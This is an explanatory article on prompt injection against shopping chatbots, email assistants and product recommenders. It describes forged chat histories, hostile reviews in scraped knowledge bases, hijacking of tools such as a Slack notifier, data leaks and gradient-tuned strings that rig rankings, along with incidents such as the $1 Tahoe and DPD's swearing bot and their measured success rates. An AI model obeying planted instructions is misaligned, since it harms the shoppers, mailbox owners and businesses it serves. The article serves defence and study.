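# Prompt injection in online shopping assistants and automated email software

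## Why AI assistants in shops and mailboxes follow instructions from strangers

Prompt injection is an attack on software that runs on a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. The attacker writes text that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions instead of the developer's or user's. Shopping and email assistants give attackers many opportunities because they process text that other people wrote, such as product descriptions, customer reviews and incoming mail. Most shopping sites let any customer post a review, and anyone who knows an email address can send a message to it.

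The term "prompt injection" dates from September 2022. Riley Goodside had asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to translate a text into French. The text was an instruction to ignore the translation request and print a taunt, which GPT-3 did. A longer prompt warning the model that the text might contain tricks also failed. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, the software developer Simon Willison (2022) described this as a security hole and named it after SQL injection, an older attack on databases. In that attack, a carelessly written program inserts a visitor's input directly into a database command, so the database will run any fragment of a command the visitor types.

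Database programmers prevent SQL injection by sending the command separately from the visitor's text, so the database never treats the text as part of the command. In his first post on prompt injection, Willison hoped language models could work the same way, with one slot for instructions and another for data. Four days later, in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison (2022) admitted that he knew no reliable way to stop the attack. In April 2023 he added a note to his first post that separate slots looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build on the current architecture of these models.

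### One sequence of text

Suppose a customer asks a shop chatbot, the assistant on a shop's own website, whether a certain kettle is quiet. Before the model answers, the software around it assembles an input. The input starts with the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, which tell the model to be polite and discuss only the shop's products, and list the functions it may call. The earlier messages of the conversation and the question about the kettle follow. The software then searches the shop's pages for passages that match the question and adds them, a step called retrieval. These passages may include the product description and a few reviews. If the model calls a tool, such as a function that looks up an order, the software adds the result to the input and runs the model again on all of it.

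*When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025) examines 17 chatbot plugins used on more than 10,000 websites. Most of these plugins can collect a website's content automatically, but their collection tools do not distinguish the shop's product descriptions from text written by customers.

The model receives all this as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Willison (2025) writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, "Everything eventually gets glued together into a sequence of tokens". Markers in the sequence show where the system prompt ends and a customer's message or a tool result begins, but the markers are tokens too, and the model computes its reply from the whole sequence at once.

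Suppose one review of the kettle starts with two ordinary sentences and then asks whoever summarizes the reviews to do so in rhyme. A human shopper would find this odd and read on. The model has a question, a polite request about the form of the answer, and a system prompt that calls for a helpful answer, so it may well reply in verse. The reviewer did not need to break into the shop's systems, because the review form is meant for submitting text.

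Email assistants can also follow instructions from strangers. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarize the morning's mail, which includes a stranger's message about a delivery that ends with a request to close the summary with a joke about penguins. If the assistant includes the joke, the stranger has controlled a small part of what the user reads. A malicious stranger could ask for something harmful, and what the assistant could then do depends on its tools. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical assistant that can read, send and forward email. The user asks only for the latest message, but that message contains an order to forward the entire inbox, and the assistant obeys.

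The same injected text can work on one run and fail on the next, since these systems do not produce the same output every time. Developers cannot simply make assistants ignore every instruction that appears in data, because people want assistants to act on what documents say. An email that asks for an invoice by Friday is data, but sending the invoice is often what the user wants done. Wallace and colleagues note that a model which never followed instructions in less trusted text would be safe from injection but much worse at its job.

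### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

In direct injection, the attacker is the person talking to the assistant. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a customer who asks a chatbot for a quote on a new car and includes instructions meant to produce a large discount. If the attack works, it harms the seller rather than the customer.

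In indirect injection, the attacker plants the text in content that the assistant reads while working for someone else, as the kettle reviewer did. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues introduced the term in February 2023 in *Not what you've signed up for*. Until then, they write, researchers had assumed that the attacker was the person using the assistant. They noted that an attacker can wait for a search to pick up a planted page or send the text straight to its target. Their example of the second route was email, which spam detectors, personal assistants and new mail programs with a built-in language model would all process on arrival.

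Greshake and colleagues also tested the attack in a mock mail client, where the model could read messages, look up contacts, and write and send mail. Text planted in an email led the model to send that same text to the user's contacts. Their own assistants might then read it and do the same, spreading the text like a computer worm. This test used prepared messages and had no real recipients, but the researchers also used planted text to steer a real product, Microsoft's search assistant Bing Chat. Their demonstrations showed that the attack was feasible but did not measure how often it works.

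Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call both direct and indirect injection "prompt injection", which makes sense for engineers who want one design to stop both. The distinction is still useful for shops and mailboxes because it usually shows who the victim is. In direct injection, a user attacks the business that runs the assistant, while in indirect injection an outsider attacks the user or the business through an assistant working on their behalf.

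People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, and Willison (2024) wrote a post to complain about it. In a jailbreak, a user tries to get around the model provider's rules, for instance to obtain a recipe for napalm. Kaya and colleagues distinguish the two by the number of parties involved. Jailbreaking involves the provider and an untrusted user, while prompt injection also involves an application developer, who stands between them and adds instructions. In prompt injection, the untrusted party may be either the user or an outside source of text. An injected instruction can therefore be harmless in itself, such as a request for a rhyme or a discount, which no provider forbids.

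The distinction between prompt injection and jailbreaking is not sharp. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) treats both as cases in which a lower-ranking instruction overrides a higher-ranking one. Still, as Willison explains in his 2025 post, developers who mistake injection for jailbreaking see it as an embarrassment for the model's vendor and ignore a vulnerability in their own product.

### Message roles and the instruction hierarchy

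The markers in the input divide the text into roles. The system role contains the developer's instructions, the user role contains what the user types, and the tool role contains results from a search, a database or a mailbox. OpenAI now splits the system role in two, keeping the system role for its own instructions and putting the developer's in a developer role ranked below it. Wallace and colleagues, at OpenAI, argued that models of the time gave text in all these roles much the same priority, as if a computer ran every program with administrator rights. They proposed an instruction hierarchy, in which system messages outrank user messages and user messages outrank tool results, and trained a model to follow it.

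In some training examples, the lower-ranking instruction fits the higher ones, such as a request that a car-sales bot speak Spanish, and the model learns to comply. In others, the instructions conflict, and the model learns to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranking one, or to refuse if no such answer exists. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo this way and report that robustness improved by up to 63% on their main tests and up to 34% on kinds of attack left out of the training. They also wrote that their models were "likely still vulnerable" to powerful attacks.

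OpenAI has since made the ranking part of its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "Chain of Command" that gives every instruction a level of authority. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, by thezvi, quotes a stricter rule from the Model Spec about outside text. By default, models should treat instructions inside quoted text, attachments and tool outputs as information, not orders.

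*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), also from OpenAI, defines the hierarchy mathematically, with the order system, developer, user, tool. B₀ is the set of all possible replies, and Cᵢ is the set of replies that satisfy the instructions of rank i. At each rank, from the highest down, Bᵢ is the overlap of Bᵢ₋₁ and Cᵢ if they have any reply in common. Otherwise, Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ and the instructions of rank i are ignored.

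A kettle review might tell a shop's chatbot to praise a rival and answer in rhyme. If the system prompt limits the chatbot to the shop's own products, the request for praise conflicts with it and should be ignored. The request for rhyme conflicts with nothing in the system prompt, so a model that only rejects conflicting instructions would still follow it. Treating quoted text as information rather than commands would prevent this. So would the assumption Wallace and colleagues made for their training data, that every instruction found in a web page or a tool result was illegitimate. But either rule needs exceptions for users who want the assistant to act on an email.

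Guo and colleagues measured how often a model's reply still respects the higher-ranking instruction when a lower-ranking one conflicts with it. Their further training raised that share for GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model, from 84.1% to 94.1% on average over 16 tests, and from 63.8% to 88.2% against human testers who adapted their attacks. This is a large improvement, but the model still failed about 12 times in 100 against those testers, which matters because an attacker can send many emails and needs only one to work.

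The instruction hierarchy is a tendency that training has put into the model, and it competes with other tendencies. It has no fixed check like the one an operating system uses to deny a program access to a file. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, gave 14 open-weight models (models anyone can download and run) harmless conflicts, such as different instructions on how to capitalize the names of data fields. In every Qwen model, a family from the Chinese company Alibaba, a policy that came first in the system message lost most of its conflicts with later lines. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, whose training included the hierarchy, mostly followed the policy when they acted. Contrary to the hierarchy, in tasks with tools or files, every model followed the same policy less often when it was in the system role than when it was labelled text in an ordinary user message,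 with gaps of 6 to 49 percentage points.

These were not attacks, and the 14 models did not include the largest commercial ones, so the figures are weak evidence of how often an injection will succeed against a given product. They do suggest that operators cannot rely on the system prompt taking priority. Operators also get little warning, since by a keyword count, at most 2.92% of the replies that settled a two-way conflict mentioned the conflict or hedged about it.

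In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) studied how models internally represent who is speaking. They wrapped identical web text in the markers of different roles and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the markers from the model's internal activity. In a conversation about gardening, the probe gave passages of the model's reasoning a score of 85% for being reasoning when they had the correct markers, 83% when they had none, and 85% when the markers attributed them to the user. The wording determined which role the text registered as, and the markers made almost no difference. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probe found the least role confusion to 70% where it found the most.

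That correlation could have other causes, but when Ye and colleagues reworded one set of attacks to remove the imitated style while keeping the argument, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. So a model may give an email some of the user's authority if it sounds like the user, however the email is labeled. Kaya and colleagues found that most of the chatbot plugins they studied do not put outside text in the low-ranking tool role at all, so the hierarchy has no label to use. Researchers disagree about whether better training can ever fix the flaw, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can give reliable guarantees.

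### Who can attack, and what they can get

If the model itself offers no firm boundary, the damage depends on the system around it. Security engineers describe that with a threat model, which for an assistant comes down to five questions:

1. Who writes the hostile text: a customer, a seller, a reviewer, or anyone with an email account?
2. Where does it enter: the chat window, a product page, a review, an incoming message?
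3. What can the assistant reach, such as order records, the mailbox or company files?
4. What can it do: only answer, or also send, buy, refund and delete?
5. Who loses: the shop, the shopper, an honest competitor, the owner of the mailbox?

In the rhyming review example, a customer writes through the review form, the chatbot sees public pages and can only talk, and nobody loses anything. If the same chatbot could issue refunds, the fourth answer (what it can do) would change, and so would the fifth (who loses what).

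Six kinds of deployment cover most of what shops and mailboxes now use:

- A shop chatbot answers customers on the shop's website or app, and may look up their orders.
- A recommender picks or ranks products on the strength of listings and reviews, which sellers and customers write.
- A buying agent searches, chooses and sometimes pays on a shopper's behalf, often across sites that the shopper has never seen.
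- A summarizer or filter condenses incoming email or sorts out the spam.
- A mailbox assistant reads a user's mail and files and answers questions about them, but sends nothing itself.
- An email agent can send mail or take other actions after reading a message.

A system is open to data theft when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and some way of communicating with the outside. Willison called this combination the "lethal trifecta" in a 2025 post. A chatbot that knows only the public catalogue has no private data to steal. An email agent meets all three conditions almost by definition, since the inbox is private, strangers write to it, and the agent can send messages.

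The mailbox assistant can leak private data even though it cannot send mail. A link in its answer, or an image that the user's screen loads automatically, can carry the data to an attacker's server inside the web address. Willison's *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* explains how Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, met all three conditions in this way. By his account, vendors have promptly fixed almost all such leaks, usually by blocking the route by which data leaves. The planted instruction can still reach the model, but the data cannot reach the attacker. This fix does not protect a shopper from a slanted recommendation or a reader from a false summary, because those attacks do not need to send data out.

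## Attacks on the chatbot of a shop website

An early and widely reported attack on a shop chatbot took place in December 2023 on the website of Chevrolet of Watsonville, a car dealer in California. According to Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023), Chris White, a musician and software engineer who was thinking about buying a car, noticed that the site's chat window ran on ChatGPT and got it to write a computer program. White posted screenshots, and other people came to the site to see what else they could get the chatbot to do. According to The Decoder, Chris Bakke got it to agree to sell him a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe, a large SUV, for one dollar. Colin Fraser posed as a manager of the dealership and got it to lower the price of another car from $18,633 to $17,300 and include extras such as a weekend at a resort.

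These were direct injections, because the attackers typed them into the chat window themselves. The dealer seems to have lost little besides the chatbot, which its supplier, Fullpath, switched off on the dealer's site. According to Business Insider, the one-dollar agreement was not legally binding. Fullpath's chief executive said that the chatbot had never disclosed confidential dealership data.

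In a statement quoted in The Autopian's *There Were More Than 3,000+ Attempts To Hack Dealership’s AI Chatbot*, Fullpath counted more than 3,000 attempts over the weekend and said that its software "thwarted every attempt". That is wrong if the screenshots are genuine. The Autopian reported in *Chevy Dealer’s AI Chatbot Allegedly Sold A New Tahoe For $1* that it could not confirm them, because the company's chatbots were refusing anything unrelated to cars by the time the magazine tried them. Business Insider read some of the logs and found that the chatbot had often refused. Most of the attempts may have failed, with a handful producing the screenshots.

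In January 2024, Ashley Beauchamp asked the chatbot of DPD, a UK delivery firm, for help with a missing parcel and got none. He then asked it to write a poem criticizing the company and to swear, and it did both (University of Sydney, 2026). DPD blamed an error after a system update the day before and disabled the AI part of the chat (Fortune, 2024). If that explanation is right, the update had weakened whatever normally kept the chatbot polite, and Beauchamp did not need to trick it. DPD faced some ridicule. When TechInformed covered the story, Beauchamp still did not have his parcel, and his post had more than 25,000 likes.

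### When a shop answers for its chatbot

A company can lose money over a chatbot's statements even when nobody attacks the chatbot. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. The reply linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which ruled out claims after travel. Air Canada refused the refund, and Moffatt took the airline to a small-claims body in British Columbia.

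In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. Negligent misrepresentation requires that a company owe the customer a duty of care and carelessly make an untrue or misleading statement, and that the customer reasonably rely on the statement and suffer a loss as a result. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and called it "a remarkable submission". It reasoned that the chatbot was part of the website and that customers had no reason to check one part of the website against another. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

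The fourth condition, reasonable reliance, distinguishes Moffatt from Bakke. Moffatt believed the chatbot and bought tickets because of it. A visitor who manipulates a chatbot into offering a car for a dollar, as Bakke did, would struggle to meet this condition because he knows that the dealer never meant to make the offer. Claims that arise from indirect injection are harder for the shop to dismiss. A customer who acts on a false answer that a stranger planted in a review is in much the same position as Moffatt, and the dispute would depend on whether the shop took reasonable care.

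This is one small-claims decision in one Canadian province, and Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of software its chatbot was. Lawyers interviewed by National Magazine also pointed out that it is unsettled whether the company that built a chatbot owes the shop's customers a duty of care. Publicity may matter as much as law. Canadian Auto Dealer's *It’s okay to stub your toe* (2026) describes a chatbot called Quinn that offered a customer C$27,162.79 for his car on behalf of BMW Toronto, after confusing his loan balance with the purchase price. The dealer withdrew the offer, then reinstated it after the broadcaster CBC contacted the dealer.

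### The parts of a shop chatbot

The customer sees only a chat window, which the shop's page loads into the browser. Small businesses usually get it from a plugin, an add-on that connects a website to a commercial model. Kaya and colleagues studied seven plugins for WordPress, a popular program for building websites, and ten that work on any site. With the WordPress plugins, the shop's own server sends the customer's message to the model provider, and the shop pays the provider directly. The other ten send the message through the plugin vendor's server, and the shop pays the vendor a regular fee.

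Whichever server is between the customer and the model assembles the model's input. An attacker may be able to insert text at several points in this process, and the model provider can see only the finished input.

Kaya and colleagues found the 17 plugins on 10,417 websites in an August 2024 copy of the public web, and on 17,474 by April 2025. They visited 200 of the sites and got an answer from a chatbot on 125. The study left out the more expensive customer-service systems that larger companies buy, such as Zendesk and Intercom, because the researchers considered them less prone to these faults. Its results therefore describe the chatbots of small shops and organizations, although the list also included local governments and international airports.

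### Forged conversation history

Each time the customer writes, the software resends the earlier messages to the model, so it must store them somewhere. Some plugins keep them on a server or with the model provider. Eight of the 17 plugins, used on about 8,000 websites, keep them in the customer's browser, which sends back some or all of the history with each new message.

Visitors can change what their browsers send, and none of the eight plugins checked whether the returned conversation history was genuine. An attacker could therefore invent an earlier reply in which the chatbot had agreed to something, and the model would receive it in the assistant role, which marks its own past answers. In seven of the eight plugins, the attacker could also add a message in the system role. Training on the instruction hierarchy then helps the attacker, because it teaches models to prioritize system messages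 over user messages.

Kaya and colleagues tested this on 300 randomly chosen live websites that used the most common plugin. They tried to make each chatbot reveal its system prompt, which most models resist revealing. A plain request worked on 1% of the sites, compared with 56% when they forged a message in the system role and 55% when they forged one in the assistant role. In total, they obtained prompts from 219 chatbots, or 73%.

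The researchers could not compare these prompts with the originals, and a model can make up a plausible prompt. But 76% closely matched templates that the plugin's vendor offers its customers, so most were probably real. The match also means that most contained nothing secret. A leaked prompt mainly helps an attacker plan another attack, because it shows which rules the chatbot has.

Pen Test Partners, a British security firm, found a similar mistake in the chatbot of a larger company, Eurostar, which runs trains under the English Channel. CX Today's *Eurostar’s Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds* reports that the browser sent the whole conversation to the server on every turn, and that some messages carried a cryptographic signature to show that they had passed a content check. According to TechRadar's *Eurostar chatbot security flaws almost left customers exposed to possible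 security threats*, the server properly checked only the most recent messages.

An attacker could use the gap to extract the chatbot's instructions, steer its answers and run scripts in the chat window. Pen Test Partners did not show that anyone could reach another customer's data, and Eurostar said that customer data was never at risk and that it had since dealt with the flaws. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the researchers alleged that they were warned during the disclosure that their actions could look like blackmail.

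Forged history is easier to prevent than most forms of prompt injection, because the defense does not depend on the model. The operator can store the conversation on a server, or have the server sign each genuine message with a secret key and reject any message whose signature does not match. A visitor can still type an injection into the chat window, but it will arrive in the user role, where the model gives it less weight.

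### Reviews in the chatbot's knowledge

Fifteen of the 17 plugins can build a chatbot's knowledge base by scraping, in which a program copies the text of the shop's pages, including customer reviews. These scrapers remove the page layout and keep all the visible text, so reviews and product descriptions look alike when they reach the model. Many repeat the scraping at intervals to keep the chatbot up to date. A review containing a prompt injection can stay in the knowledge base and affect one customer after another, whereas a forged chat history affects only the attacker's own conversation.

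Seven of the fifteen plugins insert the scraped text in the system role, which gives a stranger's review the same authority as the developer's instructions. Four use the assistant role, three use the user role, and only one uses the tool role. The researchers could read the requests of some plugins. For most of the others, they asked the chatbot five times which role the text had come in and took the majority answer. This method gave the right answer in their tests, but it is less certain than reading the requests.

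To find out how often reviews reach a chatbot, Kaya and colleagues randomly selected 100 e-commerce websites with working chatbots from the most common plugin. Of these, 41 let customers submit reviews or comments, and 36 showed them on product pages. They asked the chatbots on those 36 sites questions such as why a particular customer had complained about a product. Thirteen chatbots answered with details from the reviews.

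The researchers planted nothing, so the audit shows that strangers' text reaches the model on 13 of the 100 sites, but not whether an instruction in such a review would work. The number of exposed sites is probably higher than 13, since the researchers asked each chatbot at most five questions and several chatbots refused to discuss individual customers. Guest posts, support threads and social media feeds can also put strangers' text on a shop's pages. A review can affect which products an assistant recommends as well as what a chatbot answers.

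Shop owners are unlikely to notice these attacks. Thirteen of the fifteen plugins do not show the owner which scraped passages went into an answer, and the dashboards of the eight plugins that accept forged histories do not display the forged messages. The University of Sydney attributes the DPD and Air Canada cases to inadequate oversight, but even an owner who read these logs carefully would see an odd answer without the text that caused it.

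### What the attacker can do with tools

When Kaya and colleagues began their study in mid-2024, most website chatbots could only produce text. The most common plugin introduced tools in February 2025, and by April the researchers had found 144 chatbots that used them. Web search was active on 43, appointment booking on 40, and staff notifications through Slack, a workplace chat service, on 10. Another 42 had custom tools built by the websites' developers. Information leaked by the plugin suggested that these tools could query databases, look up orders, help recover passwords and write emails.

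The researchers did not test the custom tools, because doing so could have changed real records, and nobody knows how many of these tools an attacker could misuse. The risk depends largely on where a tool checks the customer's identity. If the shop's server releases an order only to the account that placed it, injected text cannot make the server release someone else's. But if the tool accepts any order number and the only safeguard is a system prompt asking the model to be careful, an attacker who persuades the model can get other customers' orders.

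Kaya and colleagues built their own chatbot to measure how a plugin's design affects an attack. They gave it 35 product pages from Nalgene, a maker of water bottles, and tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, running each combination of settings ten times. They wrote three system prompts based on those they had found on live sites. The loosest told the chatbot to act as a sales agent, the second forbade work outside that role, and the third also explicitly forbade programming.

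One attack, task hijacking, tried to make the sales chatbot write a short program, roughly as White did at the Chevrolet dealer. The shop pays for every answer, and criminals have already resold access to hijacked AI accounts. Another attack, tool hijacking, used the chatbot's Slack tool, which the shop had configured to notify one staff channel when a customer mentioned certain topics. The attack succeeded if the chatbot posted a harmful web address to the company-wide channel, where an employee might click on it.

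The table gives the share of runs in which each attack succeeded, averaged over the models. Only the five OpenAI models accept extra system messages, so the first column of results covers those five and the other columns cover all eleven.

| Attack and system prompt | Forged system message | Forged assistant message | Ordinary user message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, loose prompt | 98% | 59% | 10% |
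| Programming, strict prompt | 62% | 38% | 0% |
| Programming, strict prompt that bans coding | 24% | 15% | 0% |
| Slack tool, loose prompt | 30% | 48% | 37% |
| Slack tool, strict prompt | 40% | 67% | 38% |
| Slack tool, strict prompt that bans coding | 60% | 71% | 37% |

Kaya and colleagues report that task hijacking succeeded 25–100% of the time when the plugin let the attacker break the role boundaries, and 0–25% of the time when it kept them. The two stricter prompts also helped a great deal. With either one, no ordinary user message got the chatbot to write a program, although forged messages often still did.

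In the commercial models tested here, the role of a message changed the outcome considerably, which qualifies the finding by Ye and colleagues that role markers barely affected how models internally represented a passage. Providers train at least some of these models to treat messages differently according to role, and that training seems worth keeping even if the wording of an attack also affects whether it succeeds.

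Strict prompts did not protect the Slack tool. Forged system messages succeeded twice as often with the strictest prompt as with the loosest. This is probably because the strict prompts limit what the chatbot talks about, while the rules for when to call a tool and with what details are in a separate block of text. A request to write a program breaks the rule about staying in role as a sales agent, but an instruction to send a different notification does not, because sending notifications is part of this chatbot's job.

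The averages combine models with very different results. Kaya and colleagues write that ordinary user messages hijacked the tool in 20–100% of cases, depending on the provider, but their detailed results give 0–2% for OpenAI's models, 33–40% for Anthropic's and 100% for Google's Gemini models. Nearly all of Anthropic's failures came from one small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each setting was run only ten times, so small differences could easily be due to chance, but a gap between 0 and 100% is unlikely to be. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates may not hold for their successors.

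### A hostile review in the test shop

In the indirect version of the experiment, the customer was honest and the attack came from a comment on a product page. When the customer asked about a bottle, the software retrieved the comment along with the rest of the page. The comment was meant to make the chatbot search the web for a rival brand and show the customer the links.

With the loosest system prompt, the attack succeeded in 41% of runs when the software appended the retrieved text to the system prompt, and in 13% when it put the text in the tool role. Several real plugins append it to the system prompt, perhaps to make sure the model uses it. Some of the more capable models did worst with this arrangement. OpenAI's o4-mini followed the comment in all ten runs and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in nine, while the smaller GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku never did. Kaya and colleagues suggest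 that the more capable models are better at following any instruction in the system prompt, including one that a stranger wrote.

The researchers also put tags around the retrieved text to mark it as data, which helped moderately. When they combined the tags with the strictest system prompt and the tool role, no OpenAI or Anthropic model followed the comment in any run, but Gemini 2.5 Pro still followed it in eight runs out of ten. A shop can therefore use all three defenses and still be vulnerable because of the model it chose.

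These figures probably understate what a determined attacker could achieve, because Kaya and colleagues set out to compare designs rather than find the strongest attack. They wrote five versions of each injected message and kept the one that worked best in trials on some of the models. A real attacker could keep revising the text until it worked on a particular shop.

### Two inexpensive defences

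Kaya and colleagues doubted that plugin developers would adopt the stronger defences in the research literature, because of the work and running costs involved, so they built two cheaper ones. The first, UGCBuster, separates customers' text from the shop's. Reviews usually sit in their own section of a page's code, so UGCBuster groups the text by its position in the code and asks a language model which groups look like customers' writing, based on features like usernames, dates or star ratings. The shop can then leave those sections out of the text the chatbot draws on.

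In a small test on three pages from each of ten real shops, UGCBuster found the right sections with one false alarm, at about five cents a page. Leaving out reviews makes the chatbot less useful to customers who want to ask what other buyers thought. A shop can instead keep the reviews, mark them clearly and insert them in the tool role, which reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it.

The second defence uses a language model to rewrite each tool's instructions to include rules against hijacking, such as a rule that the Slack tool may post only to the channel the shop has configured. In repeated experiments, this cut the attacks' success rates by 40–75%, so an attack that had always worked would still succeed in at least a quarter of attempts. For the Slack tool, setting the channel in the shop's own code would be more reliable than a written rule, because no message could redirect the notification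 if the model had no way to change the channel.

The reviewers who accepted the paper for a 2026 security conference noted that neither defence had been tested against strong attacks designed to defeat it. UGCBuster, for instance, uses a language model to read the same hostile text it is supposed to keep away from another language model.

### How the vendors responded

Kaya and colleagues reported the forged-history flaw to all eight affected vendors in October 2024, and four replied within three days. By December, the vendor of the most common plugin had moved the conversation history to its server and issued stricter system prompts that forbid programming tasks. This fixed the flaw on about 4,000 of the roughly 8,000 websites known to be exposed.

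The vendor of the second most common plugin, on about 2,400 sites, acknowledged the flaw but said some of its customers' setups rely on being able to modify messages. Its plugin now logs a warning when it detects a forgery but remains vulnerable. The other six vendors either did not reply or had not fixed the flaw when the researchers published their paper in November 2025.

The researchers also told the two largest vendors about the risk from scraped reviews, and neither had acted on it. Accepting a forged history is a recognizable programming error with a known fix, whereas scraping reviews is a feature that shops want. A vendor that changed it would have to decide which text on a customer's website to distrust.

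### An unconfirmed report about a major retailer

There is much less public evidence about the chatbots of large retailers. Rein Security, a security company, says it found a chain of five weaknesses in a major retailer's shopping assistant on 12 March 2026. SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain* summarizes the company's account. The assistant can fetch pages from other websites to compare products, which let the researchers feed the model their own text. A filter meant to keep conversations on shopping did not cover every input equally.

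Rein Security says it then obtained the assistant's internal instructions and information about its tools, and finally ran its own code in the system behind the assistant. If true, this is far more serious than a chatbot agreeing to sell a car for one dollar. How serious it is depends on whether that system was isolated from the retailer's other computers. Rein Security says it modified no production systems and saw no customer data.

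Rein Security reported the weaknesses to the retailer on 13 March and said they were still present when it published its findings on 16 July. It withheld the retailer's name for legal reasons, so outsiders cannot check the account. Rein used the case to argue that filtering a model's input and output is not enough and that businesses need to monitor what their AI agents do internally. The argument is reasonable, but Rein is a security firm, and its account should count as a vendor's claim until someone confirms it.

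### Threat model for a shop chatbot

The answers to the five threat-model questions differ between a visitor who attacks through the chat window and a reviewer who attacks through the shop's pages. Support systems that take in email or web forms and act without an employee's involvement have additional entry points.

| Question | Hostile visitor | Hostile reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the text? | Anyone who can open the shop's website | Anyone the shop allows to post a review or comment |
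| Where does it enter? | The chat window, or a forged history if the server does not check it | A product page that the software scrapes and later adds to other customers' chats |
| What can the assistant reach? | Its system prompt, the shop's pages, and any order records or databases connected to it | The same, plus whatever the honest customer types or may look up |
| What can it do? | Do unrelated work, make false offers, misuse tools such as staff notifications | Mislead customers, promote a rival, call tools during an honest customer's chat |
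| Who loses? | Mainly the shop, and other customers if a tool releases their records | The customer who believes the answer, and the shop, which may lose the sale or have to pay for the mistake |

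## Product listings and reviews that manipulate AI recommendations

Unlike a buying agent, a recommender leaves the choice to the shopper. Guo, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition*, call this mode "assistance" and give Amazon's Rufus and ChatGPT's shopping research as examples.

Someone can profit from manipulating a recommender without stealing any data, because a higher place in the list is worth money. *Can It Reach the Generator?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much these assistants matter by citing a figure Amazon has reported, that shoppers who use Rufus are over 60% more likely to complete a purchase. The figure does not prove that Rufus causes the purchases, since people who consult it may already have been readier to buy, but it gives sellers a reason to want its recommendation.

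### From the shopper's question to the list

When a shopper asks a large shop's assistant for a quiet kettle under $50, the software first narrows down the catalogue, which is too big to fit into a model's input. A retriever scores every listing by how well it matches the question, using shared words or similarity of meaning. A reranker, often a language model, then reorders the best matches. The generator, the model that writes the answer, reads the top of that list. In the pipeline Yin and colleagues built, the reranker receives ten products, and the generator receives five and recommends three.

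The seller writes the title and description and supplies the pictures. *C3H* (2026), which studies attacks through both text and images, calls editing these fields a standard capability on major shopping platforms. The platform may check the changes, as *VirusCascade* (2026) assumes in its threat model. The seller's text affects all three steps: whether the listing matches the question, how it compares with its rivals, and what the generator can use to explain its choice. The seller does not control the shopper's question, the platform's prompt or the competitors' listings.

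A reviewer cannot change a product's title or description, and reviews matter only if the system passes them to one of the models. But a reviewer can add text to a competitor's page, which a seller normally cannot edit. The survey *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) includes reviews among the texts that attackers can rewrite to promote or demote a product.

### An early test with coffee machines

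Kumar and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility*, showed that a few words of apparent gibberish on a product page could change a model's recommendation. They gave Llama-2, an open-weight model from Meta, a list of ten fictitious coffee machines and asked for an affordable one. The model almost never recommended the ColdBrew Master, which cost $199. The researchers then added a short string of tokens to that machine's listing.

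An algorithm found the string by starting with placeholder characters and repeatedly replacing one token with another to make the model more likely to start its list with the target product. It chose the replacements using the model's gradients, which indicate how a small change in the input would affect the output. The algorithm minimized −log p("1. ColdBrew Master" | input), where p is the probability that the model gives to that opening. An attacker needs the model's weights to compute the gradients.

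After 100 rounds, the ColdBrew Master ranked first, and the model's reply described it as relatively inexpensive. When the researchers shuffled the products, the string improved the machine's rank in only about 40% of runs and made no difference in most of the others. For an $89 machine that usually came second, a string tuned on one fixed order was about as likely to lower its rank as to raise it once the order changed. Tuning the string on shuffled lists largely fixed this for both machines.

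Kumar and Lakkaraju assumed that the software would always retrieve the target product. That was reasonable for a first demonstration, but a real shop has thousands of other listings, and the software may not retrieve the target and pass it to the generator.

### When the listing must first survive retrieval

Yin and colleagues tested seven attacks, including the one from 2024, on data from Amazon product searches. They used 200 queries for each of two retrievers and had Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, do both the reranking and writing. They attacked listings that originally ranked sixth or tenth, too low to reach the generator without an attack. An attack succeeded if the product appeared among the three recommendations.

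The researchers compared two protocols. With a frozen context, as in earlier studies, the edited listing kept its place among the candidates however the attacker changed the text. In the end-to-end protocol, the researchers put the edited listing back into the catalogue and reran the search, so the listing could lose its place because of the edit. The reranker was active in both protocols. The figures below are for listings that had ranked tenth, averaged over the two retrievers.

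| Text added to the seller's listing | Still retrieved after the edit | Success, frozen context | Success, end to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed command to the model | 59% | 44% | 15% |
| Model-written text in the style of a review | 92% | 55% | 47% |
| Model-written text in the style of an argument | 95% | 50% | 54% |
| Model-written text chosen by a branching search | 88% | 57% | 40% |
| Strings tuned with gradients (three methods) | 71–77% | 1–2% | 1–2% |

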